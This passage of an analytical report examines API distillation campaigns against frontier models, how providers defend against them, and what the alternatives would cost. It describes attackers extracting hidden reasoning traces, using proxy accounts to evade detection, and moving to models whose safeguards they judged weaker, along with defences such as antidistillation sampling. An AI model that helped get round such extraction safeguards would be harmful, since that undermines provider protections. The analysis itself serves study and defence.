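On 30 September, OpenAI published a more specific case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign's operators sought protected reasoning, the part of a model's reasoning trace that OpenAI hides from customers. Outsiders have at times obtained protected reasoning from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and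 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and left open whether the rest was related. As Johnson points out, OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. The prompts seen on the two peak days were far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models.

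In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, had already made a more serious accusation against Moonshot, alleging that it had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, on a large scale to build its own flagship, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which Xia sarcastically called a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

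The reply is funny but only partly convincing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which leaves 36 days. That is still too short to pretrain a large model, but a company that already had a pretrained model could fine-tune it on new answers in that time. The company could also have trained on answers from older Claude models long before. However, Anthropic's September report does not clearly support the accusation about Fable. According to the report, the campaigns targeted the less capable Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned.

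China's government rejected the American claims and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers outside Moonshot also objected, some pointing to the lack of evidence and others to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

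### How much text the companies collected

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) concludes that even a third of that total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates were used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1.

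A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 data, or about one order of magnitude larger. The three companies' shares were very unequal. If every exchange was equally long, MiniMax collected roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens, Moonshot 32 to 85 billion, and DeepSeek 1.4 to 3.8 billion, which is less than the R1 data. At the same length, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks in July would come to more than 100 billion tokens.

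These amounts are small for pretraining. Pretraining the first Inkling took more than a hundred times Lambert's upper estimate. But they are very large for fine-tuning on reasoning and agentic tasks, and the success of the models distilled from R1 suggests that a few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model substantially. The volume of data therefore probably didn't hold these companies back. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they chose the right questions, got usable reasoning and trained well on the result.

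### Whether the resulting models improved

Anthropic states that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not give scores for those models with and without the data. Its September report adds that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training answers contained little about those subjects. If that holds up, a developer withholding a flagship would need to block more than the dangerous questions. But the report describes the finding in a few sentences and gives no measurements.

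In October, Anthropic published one pair of figures. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. As in OpenAI's similar experiment, full traces helped, but the student trained on summaries was still strong. The two scores alone don't show how much the summaries improved that student, because that depends on its score before training on them.

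According to CNAS, outsiders cannot determine how much distillation helped the accused companies' own models. They would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but they lack the starting model, the company's private training data and the collected answers. The runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The dispute over how much distillation matters

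CNAS nonetheless regards distillation as a reliable way for Chinese developers to follow closely behind American ones. Its main argument is that well-run firms in a highly competitive market would not put so much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. This is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it gives little reason to think distillation is the main source of progress, because a company would buy a rival's answers even for a modest gain if they cost little compared with its other training.

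CNAS also cites Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that China's AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. CNAS also notes that China has few firms selling expert-written data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a large business in the United States. Claude could fill this gap, and the requests for grading and task-writing that Anthropic describes fit that explanation well.

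The benchmark evidence is ambiguous, as CNAS admits. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. They may have learned programming from American models, or their developers may have put their limited resources into programming because it is profitable.

SCSP similarly links extraction to a shrinking American lead. It charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models using an Epoch AI index that combines over 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP acknowledges that the narrowing gap does not prove extraction caused it, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

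The timing counts against the strong claim that distillation explains most of the narrowing gap. Most of the narrowing came before 2025, but the largest distillation campaigns that any provider has measured took place in 2026. Earlier campaigns may have gone undetected, and OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. Still, DeepSeek credits R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a teacher model.

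Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think distillation is useful but not the main driver. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that nearly everyone uses it. Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert also thinks it is hard to say how much of a model's ability came from its teacher. A developer might use GPT to make training data for a small document-reading model, use that model to convert millions of documents to text, and then train a new model on the text. Some of GPT's ability may have reached the last model, but no one could measure how much.

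This position fits the evidence best, though partly because it is a weaker claim. It explains why companies with strong research teams still want Claude's answers. But Lambert was responding to the February report, in which DeepSeek's share was tiny, and the volumes Anthropic reported in September were many times larger. Lambert also repeats a suggestion by the investor Kevin Xu that dependence on distillation may stop Chinese companies from learning how to take the lead. If Xu is right, distillation could help them greatly in staying close to the leaders but do very little to help them get ahead.

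Distillation through an API can copy a teacher's capability. R1's students learned from text alone, and the students in OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments learned a good deal even from summaries. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, has called distillation through an API impossible, which is nearly correct only if distillation means matching the teacher's full probabilities.

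### How far open models trail

If distillation let others copy a flagship quickly, open models should follow closed ones closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model,

lag = date its weights came out − date a publicly available closed model first reached its score

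The second figure in the table moves the end date to 3 December 2026, so it keeps growing until a better open model appears.

| Open model | Lag at release of weights | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on that date, scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

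The lag is a rough measure because closed models come out at intervals. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag runs from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, and a somewhat weaker open model would have had the same lag if it still beat every earlier closed model. Holding back finished weights for safety tests also adds to a developer's lag without making its model worse. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind an unreleased flagship is longer than the table shows.

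Distillation may not explain the three months between Kimi and Ergo. American officials have accused Moonshot of distillation, and these reports contain no such accusation against Amazon, but the two companies also differ in their pretraining data, model designs, reinforcement learning and years of experience with large models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with an enormous computing budget of its own, and none of the campaigns described here involved that model, yet it was only 71 days behind. A short lag is therefore consistent with successful distillation, but also with a capable developer using methods known across the field.

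### What the accused companies already had

The accused companies had pretrained large models before they trained on Claude's outputs, and they had the staff and hardware for large-scale reinforcement learning. An outsider with only the small siblings could in principle buy the same outputs, but the weaker base models and the capacity gap between teacher and student would limit the results.

Even if someone proved that half of Kimi K3's recent improvement came from Claude, this would not imply that the owner of an 8-billion-parameter sibling could close half the gap to its flagship. Moonshot has published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, so anything these models learned from Claude is now available to download. CNAS notes that other Chinese developers can freely distil from whichever company extracted the skills first. Anyone else can do the same. For general capability, a strong open model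 from another family may therefore be a better starting point than the flagship's own siblings.

### How far providers can close the route

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it does not mean that distillers collect 90 percent fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects. If a campaign learned to avoid detection, its extraction would be wrongly counted as a reduction.

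Even a real reduction of this size might leave enough data to train on. Alibaba made 151 million exchanges in three months. If the number of exchanges fell by the same proportion, 1.5 to 15 million would remain, which is still more than the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1.

The measures include classifiers that detect extraction attempts, bans on tens of thousands of accounts, and charges for blocked requests. Another, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, restricts how customers can reuse the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning. It applies to all API accounts on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older ones. This restriction forces some honest customers to rewrite their software. Anthropic also says that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and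 that providers have a financial incentive to do nothing.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's simulated attacks that extracted protected reasoning fell from 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attempts succeeded at the same rates, collecting 800,000 traces would take about 1.5 million attempts on the older model and 400 million on the newer one. Real attackers would need fewer attempts, because they can repeat whatever works until the company notices. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

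A different kind of defence makes the teacher's text less useful for training students. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the teacher chooses some of its words according to how much they would harm a model trained on them, while keeping its own answers accurate. In a talk of the same title, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University described a setting in which the teacher still got 80 percent of problems right but the student's accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 45. The altered traces looked mostly normal, with occasional absurdities such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter thought an attacker could probably get round the method by filtering the text. Another reason not to rely on it is Javaheri and colleagues' finding that defences often fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

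Attackers can also change teachers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Switching works for someone who wants any strong model, but not for someone who wants an ability that only one flagship has. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

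The American government has so far added little to these technical limits. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The office announced steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

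Lambert supports stopping the abuse of APIs but fears that hasty rules would mostly hurt American academics and small companies, who depend on ordinary distillation and Chinese open models, while the Chinese companies continued anyway. The memorandum did not immediately deter them, since all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took place in the three months after it was issued.

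## What each route costs beside pretraining a new large model

A flagship's answers are cheap enough that several companies have bought millions of them. Whether this or any other route makes sense for an outsider depends on what it would cost to pretrain a large model from random weights instead. The final training run alone costs less than many people outside the big developers had assumed.

### What a new flagship takes to train

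Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, though it cannot see their figures. If so, another company would need more compute to train an equally good model.

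"Most" allows for exceptions at the top of the range, where flagships are. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5, which is a guess.

To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

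cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its assumed utilisation in pretraining is 15 to 35 percent, and its assumed price is $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, every 10²⁴ operations cost about $2.25 million. That cost falls to $1.2 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and rises to $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.

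A run of 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $225 million, with a range of $120 million to $560 million. Nesov's guess for Fable 5 would come to about $670 million. Newer chips, lower-precision arithmetic and changing rental prices would change these figures, and better algorithms will soon make them outdated. Comparisons between routes are more reliable, because the price of a GPU-hour affects every route equally.

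### The cost of everything before the final run

The final training run is a small part of a developer's spending. Denain and Wu compared estimated final training costs with total R&D compute spending at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
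| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. The percentages are rough. A single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs. The figures cover only compute and exclude staff and purchased data.

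Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than its predecessor but probably took more compute to develop, counting experiments. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, as You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so these totals don't show what a model costs, but they do show that $225 million is small relative to what these companies spend on compute.

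An outsider copying a known result should need fewer experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. In any case, no one has published a recipe for enlarging a sibling to flagship scale, so an outsider who tried it would probably need a budget for more than one clean run.

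### The Llama 4 calculation

Llama 4 shows how large the apparent saving in compute can be. This table lists training operations estimated with the rule of thumb 6 × active parameters × tokens. The 30 trillion tokens for Behemoth is an assumed figure, between those reported for Maverick and Scout.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
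| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | $117 million | $62–291 million |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | $9.2 million | $4.9–23 million |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $5.0 million | $2.7–13 million |
| Maverick enlarged to Behemoth's active size | 288 billion | 1 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million | $2.1–9.7 million |

Enlarging Maverick to Behemoth's size and training it on 1 trillion tokens takes about 3 percent of Behemoth's training compute. Both models have the same number of active parameters, and Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training a Behemoth-sized model from random weights on 1 trillion tokens would also take 3 percent, and nobody would expect the result to match Behemoth. The saving is useful only if Maverick's weights make up for most of the missing 29 trillion tokens, and no experiment comes close to showing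 that.

One trillion tokens is also very little for a model this large, about 3.5 per active parameter. At 20 per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio for a new model, the run would need 5.8 trillion tokens and cost about $22 million, or 19 percent of Behemoth's cost. An enlarged model might need fewer tokens, although the scaling law for upcycling implies that the efficient amount of new training rises steeply with model size.

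Researchers have tested increases in active parameters of up to about fourfold, and this route requires a seventeenfold increase, to 288 billion. A cautious developer would go in steps, say to 34, 68, 136 and finally 288 billion. With 1 trillion tokens at each step, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $7 million. The three smaller steps together cost less than the last one, so going in steps would less than double the cost. If the developer also needed experiments in the same proportion to final runs as MiniMax's, the total would be about $31 million.

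Upstage trained Solar Open 2 almost from scratch using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $2.4 million at these rates. Enlarging Maverick in a single step costs more. Someone with $4 million could therefore either try that enlargement, whose value is unknown, or train a new, smaller model with a modern design on about 12 trillion tokens.

Even the stepwise enlargement would use too few operations to fall under a rule based on training compute. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网. Maverick's pretraining and the four steps together come to about 5.4 × 10²⁴, just over half the lower threshold. How much this matters depends on how well the enlarged model would perform.

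### Small enlargements and merges

ServiceNow's first enlargement was far smaller, to 15 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens of training. It took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost $20,000 at the central rate and $11,000 to $51,000 across the range of rates. A cluster of 64 GPUs could finish it in about a week. The next 68 billion tokens, mostly worked reasoning, would add about $14,000. Together the two stages used 0.03 percent of the compute in a Behemoth run.

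These sums exclude trials of different ways to add layers, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Denain and Wu put GPU utilisation during this training at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 5 percent, each operation would cost five times as much as in the pretraining estimate.

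A merge needs no training if the models already exist. Averaging the weights takes a few operations per parameter, and most of the expense comes from finding the best merge. Suppose someone tests 100 merges of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with answers of 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the tests take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even at a tenth of the usual training utilisation, the search would cost about $300.

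Branch-Train-MiX costs more because it requires training the specialists. It took 926 GPU-days, or about $44,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is less than half the difference in training compute between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, it is also less than a quarter of the compute used to pretrain the 13B model.

### Buying the flagship's answers

The price of a distillation dataset depends mainly on the kind of answers it contains. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1's students. At Qwen4-Max's launch prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a dataset of that size with 500-token questions and 5,000-token answers would cost $600 for the questions and $18,000 for the answers.

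Training a 32-billion-parameter sibling once on the 4 billion tokens of answers would take 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations and cost about $1,700. Three passes would cost about $5,200. Data and training together would cost under $25,000, about a hundredth of one percent of the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run.

In practice an outsider would pay more. Customers pay for hidden reasoning too, so if only a fifth of the billed output were visible, collecting the same 4 billion tokens of visible text would cost $90,000. If half the answers were discarded as wrong or useless, the cost would double to $180,000.

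Long tasks are much more expensive, because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half written by the model and half returned by the software it uses. The customer pays for 50,000 output tokens and almost 5 million input tokens, which comes to $7.65. A hundred thousand such tasks would cost $765,000, about 40 times as much as the question-and-answer set, though the flagship would write only slightly more text. Some developers charge a tenth of the normal price for input that the model has already processed, which would reduce the bill to about $110,000.

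Defences can raise the price further. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, only 0.2 percent of attempts to extract a full trace succeeded. At that rate, 800,000 traces would cost over $9 million if each attempt cost as much as one of the Qwen questions. This figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's prices differ from Alibaba's and real attackers would probably succeed more often. Still, a defence can make full traces several hundred times more expensive while ordinary answers stay cheap.

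### Cost beside measured gain

The next table lists the compute for each route and what researchers have measured. If a study had a larger target model, the second column gives the extra compute as a share of that model's training compute. Otherwise, the share is of Behemoth's estimated training compute. An empty cell means that no figure exists or that nobody outside the developer can calculate it.

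| Method | Extra compute, as a share of a large model's run | Gain found | Test | Was a flagship the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick enlarged to Behemoth's active size, 1 trillion tokens | 3% of Behemoth's | | | |
| SOLAR: 16 layers added, then tuning | | −11% to 93% of the gap | Six tests, from chat to arithmetic | Yes, Mistral Medium |
| Apriel-Nemotron: enlargement to 15 billion parameters | 0.02% of Behemoth's | Better than the original on 11 of 12 tests | General tests | No |
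| Apriel-1.5: enlargement and other models' answers | | 77–95% of the gap | Intelligence Index | Yes, Magistral Medium |
| Upcycling Nemotron-4 15B | 0.2% of Behemoth's | 0.9 points more than further dense training | MMLU | No |
| Drop-Upcycling a 3.7-billion-parameter model | 27% of the 13-billion model's | 98% of the gap | 12 Japanese and English tests | A stand-in from the same family |
| Doubling 32 experts to 64 | 50% of the 64-expert model's | 92% of the gap | 11 tests | A stand-in of the same design |
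| Branch-Train-MiX from Llama 2 7B | Under 25% of Llama 2 13B's | 153% of the gap | Mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning | A stand-in from the same family |
| Repeating seven layers without training | 0% | 1.1 points | Open LLM Leaderboard | No |
| Llama 3 70B merged with itself | 0% | | | |
| 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 | Under 0.1% of R1's | 58–86% of the gap | Mathematics and science | The teacher, from another family |
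| Sibling trained on its own flagship's API answers | Under 0.01% of a 10²⁶-operation run | | | |

The estimate for R1's student assumes an average of 5,000 tokens per example and at least 10 trillion pretraining tokens for R1's base model.

Among the enlargements and merges with a known share of a larger model's compute, good results still took substantial compute. Drop-Upcycling and the doubling of experts closed over 90 percent of their gaps, but they used between a quarter and a half of their target models' compute. Branch-Train-MiX used a smaller share, and its high average comes largely from training on mathematics and code. The targets in all three cases were small. Nobody has measured the results of using 3 percent of a very large model's compute, which is where the advertised saving would lie.

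SOLAR and Apriel-1.5 are the only enlarged models in the table that are compared with a withheld flagship. Mistral has not published the training compute for either flagship, so it is unknown what fraction of that compute each enlarged model used. Their gains also cannot be attributed to the added layers.

Distillation gave by far the most improvement for the compute, at least in the R1 experiment. But the student there was already fully pretrained, and it learned skills that DeepSeek had largely produced after pretraining. Distillation took little compute compared with a flagship run partly because the student's developer had already done the pretraining, the most compute-intensive part of such a run.

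The most useful empty cells to fill are in the last row. An outsider could fill them by testing a sibling before and after training it on its flagship's answers. At under $25,000 for a simple dataset, this wouldn't require a large grant. Most providers' terms forbid using their models' answers to build a competing model, so a researcher would probably need permission.

### What money does not buy

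The estimates assume an outsider has good text to train on. Open collections can supply a trillion tokens, but not the developer's private material or the exact mix used to train the sibling.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks on which attempts can be graded reliably, and often simulated software for an agent to work in. These can matter more than any improvement in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, as Radar Digital reports, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences mean little. Still, a sibling enlarged until it matched the flagship's loss could remain far less capable without comparable tasks. The evidence also suggests that an outsider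 with good tasks might do better to leave the sibling at its original size and spend the money on reinforcement learning.

The cost of expertise is harder to estimate. A badly chosen learning rate or mishandled router weights can ruin an upcycled model. An experienced team would catch such mistakes in small trials, while a beginner might discover them only after spending most of the budget. Large runs also require a team to deal with hardware failures and split one model across hundreds of GPUs.

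Running the finished model adds to the cost. A model with Behemoth's nearly 2 trillion total parameters needs about 4 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which fills 50 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per GPU, running it for a year costs about $876,000. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number of GPUs to about 13, usually with some loss of quality.

Training needs far more memory because the algorithm stores other numbers alongside each weight. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the same model would need at least 400 such GPUs. With 400, the trillion-token run would take about 200 days. Renting more GPUs would shorten the run without changing the total cost much, but a newcomer would have to find someone willing to rent it a cluster of that size.

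### Using an open flagship instead

An outsider can avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading a flagship that another developer has released for free, such as Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it needs about 60 GPUs at two bytes per parameter. That makes it expensive to run, but so would be a rebuilt model of similar size.

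Further training is also affordable. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token, so one pass over 4 billion tokens of answers would take 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about $5,100. The run would be short, but it would need nearly 500 GPUs to hold the model in the usual way. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need fewer. The training would cost less than a single test run at Behemoth's scale, and the outsider would be improving a model that already performs near the frontier.

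The licence conditions on Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open are one reason to choose a different route, and size is another. A hospital or small company that can run only a 15-billion-parameter model can't use one with 2.4 trillion parameters. ServiceNow aimed its modest enlargement at this kind of user, with a single GPU.

Neither reason supports enlarging a sibling to a flagship's full size. The result would need as much hardware as an open flagship and would still be under the sibling's licence. For Behemoth, an outsider would have paid about $4 million for a chance of approaching a model that already trailed the freely available DeepSeek-R1 on Meta's own early scores.
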